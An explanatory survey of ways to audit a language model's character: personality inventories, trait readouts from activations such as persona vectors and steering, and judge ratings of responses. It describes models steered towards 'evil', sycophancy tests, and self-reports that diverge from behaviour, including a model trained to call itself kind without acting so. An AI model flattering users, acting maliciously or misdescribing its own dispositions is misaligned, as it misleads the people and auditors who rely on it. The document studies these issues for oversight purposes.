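# Reading a language model's character from its activations and from questionnaires

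## What the two measurements are

AI researchers use "character" to mean the dispositions a language model shows in its answers across unrelated subjects, such as how readily it flatters, how warm or blunt its tone is, and whether its advice tends to help or hurt people. Companies shape this character after the main training run. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this later stage, calls deliberate shaping "character training" and notes that laboratories keep making small personality changes that are hard to measure on standard benchmarks. Developers can also change a model's manner unintentionally when they add a skill through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

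Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new version of a model is more sycophantic or more malicious than the old one. The auditor can give the model a questionnaire, as psychologists often do with people, and add up its answers to get a self-report score. Researchers can also calculate a trait score, called a trait readout, from the long lists of numbers the model computes while it produces text. The auditor ultimately cares about behaviour, so researchers usually check both scores against a third measure, a rating of the model's responses to ordinary questions.

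### Giving a personality inventory to a model

A personality inventory is a questionnaire with fixed answer choices. Each item is a short statement about oneself, and the respondent marks how well it fits on a Likert scale, typically from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Much of the work on language models uses inventories of the Big Five, a standard model of human personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) also uses inventories of the Dark Tetrad (sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism), and an auditor worried about malice would probably start with those. There is no equally obvious choice for sycophancy. Agreeableness is the closest of the Big Five, but its items are mostly about kindness rather than flattery.

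Here are four agreeableness items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection. The answers are invented.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathize with others' feelings | + | 4 | 4 |
| Have a soft heart | + | 5 | 5 |
| Insult people | − | 2 | 4 |
| Feel little concern for others | − | 1 | 5 |

The last two items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. The scorer subtracts each of these two answers from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4 and a 1 becomes a 5. The four scores add up to 18, an average of 4.5 out of 5. The official IPIP instructions, *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores*, end with the sum. The average contains the same information and stays on the original scale.

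Reversed items protect the score against a respondent who agrees with everything. If two of four items are reversed, someone who marks 5 on all four gets 5, 5, 1 and 1 after reversal, which averages 3.0 instead of a perfect score. Someone who marks 3 on all four also averages 3.0, so the auditor has to look at the individual answers to tell the two apart. This is a concern with language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) identifies reverse-coded items as one place where models' answers differ systematically from people's.

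Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) describe a careful version of the procedure in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They put one item in each prompt, so that no answer could influence the next. A phrase such as "Thinking about the statement" precedes the item, and an instruction such as "please rate how accurately this describes you on a scale from 1 to 5" follows it. Where the researchers could see the model's probabilities, they took the most likely of the permitted answers. Elsewhere they restricted the output to those answers. Their main inventory was the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items for each trait, and their second was the 44-item Big Five Inventory.

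Psychologists establish that a test works by looking at how scores vary across many people, but a model is only one respondent, and if it always gives its most likely answer, its scores don't vary at all. Serapio-García and colleagues created variation by also telling the model in each prompt to match a short biography, such as one of a person who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining 50 biographies with five phrasings of the instruction and five phrasings of the scale made 1,250 simulated respondents. With 419 items across all the tests, each model gave 523,750 answers.

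The resulting statistics describe how well the questionnaire distinguishes these invented respondents. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model with no biography in its prompt, and applying the statistics to that model requires a further assumption. The questionnaire's format also needs more care with language models than with people. According to IPIP, item order and the number of response options matter little in human studies, but Serapio-García and colleagues describe language models as hypersensitive to prompting.

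### Reading a trait from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, a vector that is usually thousands of numbers long.

The articles of the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internals of language models, give the standard description of how the layers fit together. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results to it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the same account and describes the last step, which turns the stream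 into a score for every possible next token. Because the later layers take their input from the stream, it is a natural place to look for a trait.

Trait readouts rely on the assumption that a trait corresponds to a direction in this space. The general version, which Blas and colleagues call the Linear Representation Hypothesis, is that moving along a roughly straight line in the model's representations makes a concept more likely to appear in the output. Chen, Arditi, Sleight, Evans and Lindsey (2025) applied this idea to character and called the trait directions persona vectors. In outline, they used pairs of contrastive prompts to tell the model to show a trait in one set of responses and avoid it in the other, then subtracted the average activation of the second set from that of the first.

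Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Say the average activation is (4, 3) when the model writes maliciously and (1, −1) when it does not. The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). Now a new response comes in with an average activation of (2, 1). Its projection onto the direction is the dot product of the two vectors:

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

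That number means very little by itself. The malicious group's average projects to 4.8 and the other group's to −0.2, so the new response is 2.2 units above the other group's average, a bit less than halfway across the gap of 5.0. A projection of zero does not mean that the trait is absent. The scale can also differ between layers and between models, so an auditor needs reference responses from the same model at the same layer.

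A projection also discards most of what is in the activation. The point (−2, 4) projects to 2.0, as (2, 1) does, even though the two points are five units apart, the same distance as between the averages of the two groups. In a space with thousands of dimensions, activations can differ in far more ways without changing the projection, so two responses can differ enormously and still get the same value. The projection also depends on the activation's length. The activation (4, 2) points in the same direction as (2, 1) but is twice as long, so it projects to 4.0.

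Researchers also have to choose which tokens and which layer to read. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, build their trait directions from activations averaged over all the tokens of a response. Lambert describes a variant for monitoring that takes the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and uses it to predict how strongly the response will show the trait. Blas and colleagues stress that different layers have different representation spaces, and Zeng and colleagues found no layer that worked best everywhere. In their two models, steering most often peaked at layer 20 for Qwen3-8B and layer 15 for gpt-oss-20b.

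Steering changes the model by adding a multiple of the same direction to its activations while it writes. In the example, adding two units of (0.6, 0.8) moves (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.0 to 4.0. According to Lambert, a model steered gently towards "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice, and stronger steering makes it produce extreme and harmful content.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable because the papers use different units. Zeng and colleagues add as much as 2.5 times the raw difference between the groups. In the toy example, that would be a push of 12.5 units, far beyond the malicious group's average. Blas and colleagues use half the difference as their unit, which is the distance from the midpoint to either group's average.

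Successful steering is evidence that the direction has an effect on what the model writes. It does not establish that ordinary, unsteered variation along the direction tracks the trait, which is what a readout needs. (A projection is also only one way to get a readout. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations into many separate features without any trait labels, can supply the score instead.)

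### Rating what the model writes

A judge rating is a score that another language model, or a person, gives a response for how strongly it shows a trait. Researchers usually ask the model a fixed list of questions and have a judge model score each response from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues test for "evil" partly by asking what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside. The question does not name the trait, so the model has an ordinary chance to behave well or badly.

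The judge's scores and the trait direction both depend heavily on how researchers define the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which builds persona vectors from written descriptions, defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", out of malice and hatred. A careless or callous model could do a lot of damage without meeting this definition. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) has a judge model mark which kinds of evil appear in each response, based on the psychologist Roy Baumeister's list of the roots of evil, and has people validate the judge's labels. Sadism shows up noticeably in the results, while threatened egotism and idealism are rare. A score for "evil" may therefore mostly measure only some kinds of evil.

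The judge also needs checking. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, which Chen and colleagues had validated against human ratings. Both judges scored the same steered responses from a third model on evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and their ratings rose with steering in much the same way. This is a fairly light test, because it covers three of the study's 53 traits and compares only the shapes of the rating curves. gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models under study, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a model grading its own responses could introduce a bias that their comparison would not catch.

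Average ratings can also mislead by hiding how much responses vary. Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b towards evil with a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. The highest average rating was about 62, with a spread of about 44. If the spread is a standard deviation, it is close to the maximum of about 49 that is possible with an average of 62 on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the responses were either flagrantly evil or hardly evil at all, so an auditor who read 62 as "moderately evil" would misunderstand the model.

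### Reliability and validity

Researchers call a measurement reliable if it gives consistent results. For a questionnaire, this usually means that the items for one trait rise and fall together across respondents, and the most common statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Four items with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair give an alpha of 0.8. *MindShift* (2025) reports values around 0.8, about what people produce, for most of the models it tested on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. The inventory has a built-in check for inconsistent answering,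 and the scores of models that failed it by the human cutoff were untrustworthy.

A well-known weakness of alpha is that it rises with the number of items. Sixty items that correlate with each other at only 0.1 give an alpha of 0.87. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so a high alpha on it is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, and Serapio-García and colleagues also required two other reliability statistics to pass. The simplest alternative is to split the items into two halves and compare the scores. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) does this and also checks reversed items.

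Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) makes a big difference to alpha. In Serapio-García and colleagues' tests, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while the untuned model of the same size ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. A negative alpha means that scores on items for the same trait tend to move in opposite directions, which can happen when a model agrees with both plain and reversed items.

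A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with measures of different traits. Serapio-García and colleagues tested both by correlating the five scores from one inventory with the five from the other. They wanted the correlations between matching traits to be at least 0.60 and to exceed those between mismatched traits by at least 0.40 on average.

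| Model | Average correlation, same trait | Average margin over different traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, untuned | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Although these models are old by now, GPT-3.5 Turbo's row shows a problem that an auditor with only the first column would have missed. The two questionnaires agree well, but the scores for different traits are not distinct enough. A general tendency to give flattering answers could produce this pattern, since it would raise the scores for all the attractive traits together.

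The larger limitation is that both inventories are questionnaires. A correlation of 0.90 between them means that the model's self-descriptions are consistent across two formats, but any distortion that affects self-description in general will affect both. The outside criteria in this part of the study were also questionnaires. For example, the check on agreeableness was whether it correlated with low scores on a self-report test of aggression. Agreement between methods is much stronger evidence when the methods have less in common, which is why it is useful to compare self-reports with readouts and judge ratings.

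The same standards apply to a trait readout. A reliable one should give about the same result when someone rebuilds the direction from a different set of contrastive prompts. For convergent validity, it should rise with judge ratings of the same trait. For discriminant validity, a readout of malice should rise less for a merely gloomy or rude response than for a malicious one. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one piece of convergent evidence from a model fine-tuned to switch into an evil persona. Larger projections onto the evil direction went with stronger measured expression of the trait, and projections near baseline went with little or none. This is encouraging, but a deliberately installed evil mode is an easy case. The small drift that an auditor worries about after a routine update would be much harder to detect.

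### What each measure costs

| Measure | What it needs | Where the cost falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report score | Text answers | A few hundred short answers per inventory; hundreds of thousands to validate it |
| Trait readout | Activations | Building and testing a direction for each trait; very little per response after that |
| Judge rating | Text answers and a judge | A judge model's run, or a person's time, for every response |

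The questionnaire is the easiest to start with because anyone who can send the model a prompt can use it. A readout requires the model's weights, or the cooperation of whoever holds them. Zeng and colleagues report that a full search over layers and steering strengths for one trait takes 9.6 hours on a single high-end GPU in Qwen3-8B, and 12.6 hours in gpt-oss-20b. Most of that time goes to steering experiments. Once the direction exists, each reading is one dot product, which takes a few thousand multiplications, compared with the billions the model performs to produce a single token. The computation per judge rating never falls in this way. Blas and colleagues replaced large commercial judge models with small text classifiers to avoid an open-ended bill.

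Auditors of a model's character have reason to use both self-reports and readouts because the two fail for different reasons. Training a model to describe itself as kind could raise its questionnaire score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A readout does not depend on self-description, but it does depend on the direction representing the right trait, and the projection alone will not reveal whether it represents something else. Unlike questionnaires, activations also let developers screen training examples for their likely effect on character before using them, and try preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning so that the weights learn less of the trait. Outsiders who can reach a model only through a chat window are limited to the questionnaire and the judge.

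## How trait directions are built from prompts and from inventory items

Researchers build trait directions from examples of the trait at high and low levels, which they get in two main ways. Most follow Chen and colleagues and instruct the model to act out the trait or avoid it. Others start from a personality inventory and use answered items to define high and low. An auditor can project activations onto either kind of direction in the same way, so it is easy to forget that the two may represent different things.

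### The contrastive recipe

The method starts with a short, plain-language description of the trait. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each description to a strong language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message), forty questions whose answers could reveal the trait, and a rubric for scoring responses from 0 to 100. Feng and colleagues used half the questions to build the direction and the other half to test it.

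The target model then answers each question under each prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used all forty questions, so ten prompts produced 400 responses, half of them meant to show the trait. A question that pushes the model towards the same answer under every prompt won't separate the two groups of responses. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, built directions for 385 traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They had a judge model reject any scenario that mentioned either end of the trait or strongly favoured one kind of response.

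A model told to be malicious may not give a malicious answer, so a judge model scores each response and the researchers discard the failures. *Neural Transparency* kept responses that scored above 50 under the trait-showing prompts and below 50 under the others. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which built a direction for altruism, discarded both responses in a pair if either one failed, so that both groups covered the same questions. Otherwise, if a model refused to act maliciously on questions about violence but complied on questions about money, only the non-malicious group would include answers about violence, and the direction would partly represent topic. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required a coherence score of at least 50, which removes garbled text.

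Geng and colleagues used stricter cutoffs, 70 and 30, and checked the filter by having four people label 100 responses. Going by the most common label, 79% of the responses the filter kept showed the intended end of the trait, 15% were ambiguous, and 6% showed the opposite end. So roughly a fifth of the responses used to build a direction may not clearly show the intended end of the trait, although averaging over many responses reduces the effect of these errors.

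For each remaining response, the researchers average the residual stream activations over all its tokens. They then average these vectors within each group and subtract one group's average from the other's, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Averaging within each response first gives a 300-token answer the same weight as a 30-token one. *Persona Matters* also computed directions from the prompt's tokens and from the last prompt token, but used the response average in its experiments. The response average has the advantage of coming from the model's own writing, whereas an average over the prompt would include the words of the instruction.

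The subtraction gives one candidate direction per layer, and researchers usually choose among them by steering. Feng and colleagues made ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each at five layers.

| Layer | Average trait rating | "Careless" | "Calm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 96.5 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 96.3 |
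| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 96.5 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 96.5 |

Carelessness alone accounts for nearly half of the rise in the average between layers 15 and 20, so layer 20 is a less obvious choice than it seems. Steering results can't help choose a layer for calmness, because the model already scores 96.1 without steering. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose a layer separately for each trait, taking the one with the highest trait rating among those with coherence of at least 50. The best layer for steering may still not be the best one for a readout.

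Feng and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which model writes the prompts. They repeated the procedure with weaker prompt-writing models and used the resulting directions to steer Llama-3-8B on PersonalityBench, a personality benchmark. Steering scored 9.60 with Claude's prompts and 8.93 with those of a Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters. Prompting Llama-3-8B for the personality, without steering, scored 8.39. These results suggest that steering can work well with a weaker model's prompts, but they do not establish that the different prompts produced the same direction.

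Geng and colleagues named a fictional character as well as the trait in their prompts, so they could rebuild each trait's direction using different characters. They compared directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for the same trait had a median similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.003 for different traits. The directions clearly capture something specific to the trait, but any single one is fairly noisy.

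The recipe fails completely when the model won't produce responses that show the trait. The original gpt-oss-20b would not produce them when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there was nothing to subtract the other responses from. Zeng and colleagues therefore took their evil direction for this model from a fine-tuned variant, in which the trait-showing responses scored 56 on average and the others 4.

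Geng and colleagues ran into a milder version of the problem. For 18 of 54 morally loaded traits, Qwen produced too few usable examples of the harmful end when the prompt gave only the trait word. Prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning" produced enough for all 54. An auditor who wants a direction for malice will probably need a similar workaround, and the resulting direction will probably also reflect some features of fictional villains.

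### Fitting a direction to questionnaire scores

A questionnaire provides graded scores, whereas the contrastive recipe has only two groups. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, with ten items for each Big Five trait, as each of 406 fictional characters. The model gave a rating and a short explanation for each item. For example, it disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" as Tony Soprano but strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*. Adding up the ratings for each trait gave each character five scores.

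To collect activations, Frising and Balcells put a character's explanations into a new prompt as a self-description. They told the model to respond consistently with it and asked ten questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Some of these leave room for personality, such as describing a difficult decision, and others leave hardly any, such as naming the primary colours. Frising and Balcells then averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, and used linear regression to find the weights that best predict the score:

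score = w · activation + b + error

The vector of weights, w, is the trait direction.

Ten items rated from 1 to 5 can add up to only 41 different totals, so the averaging leaves very few data points per trait. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, and ordinary regression fits a weight to each. With that many weights, it can match almost any set of scores exactly, so the regression has to be tested on new material.

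Frising and Balcells tested the directions by asking the model to answer in line with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. The projections cleanly separated the high adjectives from the low ones for all five traits, most clearly in the middle to late layers. The directions evidently respond to more than the wording of the 50 items. But the adjective was in the prompt, so the test only establishes that the readout can detect a personality the model was told to adopt, while an auditor needs it to detect one that was not prompted.

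The five directions were also close to perpendicular to each other. This is weak evidence that they measure separate traits, because even random vectors are almost perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. But the directions can't be only noise, since those for the same trait from different token positions agreed reasonably well. Other researchers find more overlap between traits. Feng and colleagues' directions for "nervous" and "careless" point partly the same way, and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports overlap between agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions in the 2025 study to be perpendicular made steering much weaker.

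Frising and Balcells had mixed results with steering. They gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As they increased the steering strength from negative to positive, the choices moved from the introverted statements to the extraverted ones. This worked most reliably with directions from averaged prompt tokens, and failed with directions from the last prompt token. Five of the ten statements came from the original questionnaire, so the task was close to the material used to build the directions. The effect disappeared when the prompt included a character description. If the character was an extravert, the model kept choosing extraverted statements however strongly they steered it the other way.

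Frising and Balcells read through the steered responses to open-ended questions, without scoring them, and saw little change. They suggest that the situation in the question, such as dealing with an unhappy customer, may override the steering in the same way as a character description. The method of steering may also matter. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Zeng and colleagues add theirs at every step of generation. Adding it once, before the first word, could be enough to change which statement the model chooses without changing the tone of several paragraphs.

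Regression itself may contribute to the problem, because the direction that best predicts a trait is not always a good one to steer along. Suppose the first number in an activation equals the trait plus some noise, and the second equals the same noise. Subtracting group averages gives the direction (1, 0), because only the first number changes with the trait. Regression gives (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly the trait. The regression direction predicts the trait better, but steering with it also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the trait.

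### Writing the answers into the prompt

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, kept the subtraction but replaced trait descriptions with completed questionnaires. They used seven questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese university students had answered in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires have 114 items and 16 subscales in total, and cover empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction as well as the Big Five.

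To build the direction for life satisfaction, for example, the researchers wrote a system prompt that listed all 114 items with answers and told the model to respond as a person who gave those answers. The high version had the top answer on every life satisfaction item, the low version had the bottom answer, and the answers to all other items were random. The model then replied to open-ended questions about topics such as weekends and friendships. Ten sets of random answers and twenty questions gave 200 replies for each version. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two versions. The researchers chose the answers in the prompts, so the direction doesn't use the students' answers or the model's own.

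Hsu and colleagues describe setting all of a subscale's items to the top of the range and mention no adjustment for reverse-keyed items at this step. Nine of the 20 loneliness items are reverse-keyed, and so is one of the two items for each Big Five trait. If they followed the description literally, the "high" person on those subscales would give contradictory answers, and the resulting direction would represent the trait less clearly.

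Hsu and colleagues then used the students' data as a standard for how the directions should relate to each other. If people who feel lonely tend to be dissatisfied with life, the directions for loneliness and life satisfaction should point roughly opposite ways. They measured this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. They compared the cosines with the students' correlations using a Mantel test. The following example uses three traits and invented numbers.

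| Pair of traits | Correlation in people | Cosine of the directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive mood, life satisfaction | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Positive mood, loneliness | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Life satisfaction, loneliness | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The Mantel r is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers, which is 0.99 here. The rows are not independent, because every trait appears in more than one pair, so an ordinary significance test would be invalid. In a Mantel test, researchers instead shuffle the trait labels on one side, recalculate r, and count how often the shuffled r is at least as high as the real one. Three traits have only six possible orders, so even the best match has a one in six chance of occurring by chance. Sixteen traits have 120 pairs and about 21 trillion orders, of which Hsu and colleagues sampled 10,000.

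Qwen 14B Instruct reached a Mantel r of 0.66, Qwen 7B Instruct 0.42 and Llama 8B Instruct 0.37. The smaller models were close to zero, as were all seven base models (the versions without instruction tuning), none of which exceeded 0.14.

Items for related traits often use similar words, so a model could produce this pattern from vocabulary alone. To test this, Hsu and colleagues measured how similar the wording is for each pair of subscales, using both the model's own word representations and a separate text encoder. They then calculated how much of the match remained after removing what similar wording could predict. The average r across the 14 models fell only from 0.115 to 0.113. That average is low because most of the models show no pattern to explain. The drop for each model is more informative, and it was always less than 0.03. Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't fully explain the 0.66,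 but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that broader associations could. A model trained on a lot of psychology text may have learned to associate loneliness with dissatisfaction.

The 0.66 is also somewhat inflated, because Hsu and colleagues chose the layer after seeing which one matched best. Under a fixed rule that takes the layer nearest to 60% of the model's depth, it falls to 0.51, and the figure for Qwen 7B Instruct falls from 0.42 to 0.29. They also note that the human data come from one group of students in one language, and that the models come from only two families. The directions were unreliable in the smaller models, so a result near zero is weak evidence about what those models represent. The study doesn't establish that a model uses these directions when it answers a questionnaire.

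The result for base models should be interpreted cautiously. In a separate experiment, Hsu and colleagues gave the models a student's answers to one questionnaire, asked about items from another, and used regression to predict the student's real answers from the activations. The correlations among these predictions matched the human ones with a Mantel r of 0.82 in Qwen 14B Base and 0.84 in Qwen 14B Instruct. Regression learns from the students' scores, so part of this match comes from the human data, but the base model evidently still contains usable information that the contrastive procedure missed.

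### What the direction can mean

A direction from contrastive prompts represents the difference between acting out two descriptions, so its meaning depends on what they say. Feng and colleagues call the low end of agreeableness "self-interested" and describe it as competitive, skeptical and direct. The corresponding IPIP items are about insulting people and lacking concern for them. A blunt but considerate model would fit the first description but not the second, so two readouts labelled "agreeableness" could reasonably differ in how they score it.

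Acting also tends to involve a manner of speaking. Geng and colleagues ran the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters through the model and compared the resulting trait profiles with people's ratings of the same characters. The median correlation over all 385 traits was 0.33, which is decent for a few hundred words of dialogue. In one of the failures, Little John's blunt lines produced a cold, self-interested profile, although people rate him as a warm companion. An auditor looking for malice behind a friendly tone has reason to be careful with a readout that makes this mistake.

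The choice of prompt also changes how the directions relate to each other. Geng and colleagues compared their directions for 220 traits with people's ratings of fictional characters. The Mantel r was 0.64 with only the trait word in the prompt, 0.71 with only characters, and 0.78 with both. Some of the improvement from characters probably comes from how they were chosen, because Geng and colleagues picked each trait's characters from the extremes of the same ratings they used as the standard. If people rate the same characters as both kind and warm, the prompts for those traits will share characters, and that alone will make the directions more alike. This overlap doesn't affect the 0.64, since those prompts contained no characters.

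Inventory items have an advantage because psychologists have spent decades working out which items belong together in people. A direction built from them relies on those constructs and on the assumption that they apply to language models. Frising and Balcells' version also depends on the model's own answers, because they use regression to find whatever in the activations predicts how the model fills in the questionnaire for a character. Some agreement between this readout and the model's self-report score is therefore guaranteed.

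If the model rates every likeable character as conscientious, the conscientiousness direction will partly represent likeability. If the model also describes itself as likeable, its questionnaire score will partly represent likeability too. The two measures would then agree and both be wrong. The circularity is only partial, because the direction comes from 406 characters and the auditor is interested in the model with no character in its prompt. The two measures can still disagree, and disagreement would be more informative than agreement. Frising and Balcells could have avoided most of the problem by using human scores, since they took their characters from the same online quiz that supplied Geng and colleagues' human ratings.

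Hsu and colleagues avoid the model's own answers, but their prompts consist of questionnaire items, so their directions are still likely to reflect the questionnaire's way of dividing up personality. In the contrastive recipe, a judge model selects the examples and usually the layer, so some agreement between the finished readout and that judge's ratings is also built in. Testing on held-out questions, as Feng and colleagues do, doesn't remove this built-in agreement if the judge and the rubric stay the same.

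None of these studies compares a direction built from trait descriptions with one built from inventory answers for the same trait in the same model. Feng and colleagues and Frising and Balcells both cover the Big Five, but in different models, whose activations are not comparable. Hsu and colleagues come closest. They built both subtraction and regression directions for their subscales in Llama 8B Instruct and used each set to steer questionnaire answers. With the regression directions, the pattern of changes across subscales modestly matched the human correlations (r = 0.28, p = 0.009). With the subtraction directions, the match was weaker and could easily be chance (r = 0.14, p = 0.22), although that test used only nine of the 16 subscales. Both sets came from prompts full of questionnaire answers, so the experiment mostly compares two ways of calculating a direction from the same kind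 of source.

The missing comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could build both directions in one open model, take the cosine between them, and check whether their projections rank the same responses in the same order. They would need to compare that cosine with the cosine between each direction and a rebuilt copy of itself. If the copies match at about 0.6 for both recipes, as they did for Geng and colleagues' single-character directions, then even two recipes that capture exactly the same trait would produce a cosine of only about 0.6.

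## Studies that test questionnaire answers against behaviour

If questionnaire scores predicted behaviour well, most auditors would have little reason to look at activations. But auditors should not expect a model's scores to predict its behaviour very closely, because even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026).

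### Inventories written for people

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then ran them through five tasks adapted from psychology. Two of the tasks measure honesty, and the other three measure risk-taking, implicit bias and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer, then sees the same dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score reflects whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

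Han and colleagues ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature (which controls how random the output is) and repeated run. For each model and task, they used regression to see which traits varied with behaviour, and in which direction. About 24% of the relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, about what chance would give. Only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its relationships in the expected direction.

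This test compares each model only with itself at different settings. If a model is about equally sycophantic at every temperature, there is very little for the questionnaire to predict, so the questionnaire could fail this test and still distinguish a sycophantic model from a less sycophantic one. The persona experiment is harder to dismiss. Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on sycophancy (a coefficient of 0.03, p = 0.67).

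Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, instead tested whether traits rank in the same order in a model's self-description as in the responses it is likely to give. They used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five ready-made responses. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the responses were to their own thinking, which linked many of them to particular traits and values. Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability that each of eight open models assigned to each response, and averaged it over the responses linked to each trait.

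| Profiles compared | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two questionnaires about values | 0.74 |
| Two Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Each values questionnaire with response probabilities | 0.31 and 0.28 |
| Each Big Five questionnaire with response probabilities | 0.26 and 0.11 |

These are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With only five traits to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the results for single models are erratic, ranging from −0.80 to 0.90, and the averages are more trustworthy. People's questionnaire answers did predict which of the responses they identified with, so the two methods can agree in principle.

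The main weakness is that a response's probability depends on its wording and length as well as the attitude it expresses. A model might assign a kind response a low probability only because it would have phrased the kindness differently. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities averaged per token, which reduces the effect of length, and the gap remained. Averaging can't remove the effect of wording.

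Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour much more closely. They took questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as general advice. A language model then wrote dilemmas in which one action follows the advice and the other goes against it. People checked the dilemmas and kept 2,262. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Each of 25 models responded to each dilemma 20 times in its own words, and a judge model recorded which action each response recommended. The judge's task is easy, and its decisions matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

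Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their advice, using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that models couldn't pick an obviously right answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The midpoint of the scale isn't comparable to recommending the impulsive action half the time, because the rate of impulsive advice depends on how tempting the dilemmas make that action. Comparing models with each other is fairer, and the models that rated themselves as more impulsive often didn't give more impulsive advice than the others. The same was true of the other three traits. These results may not extend to other kinds of behaviour, since a model that tells a user to take a risk might be cautious when it acts on its own.

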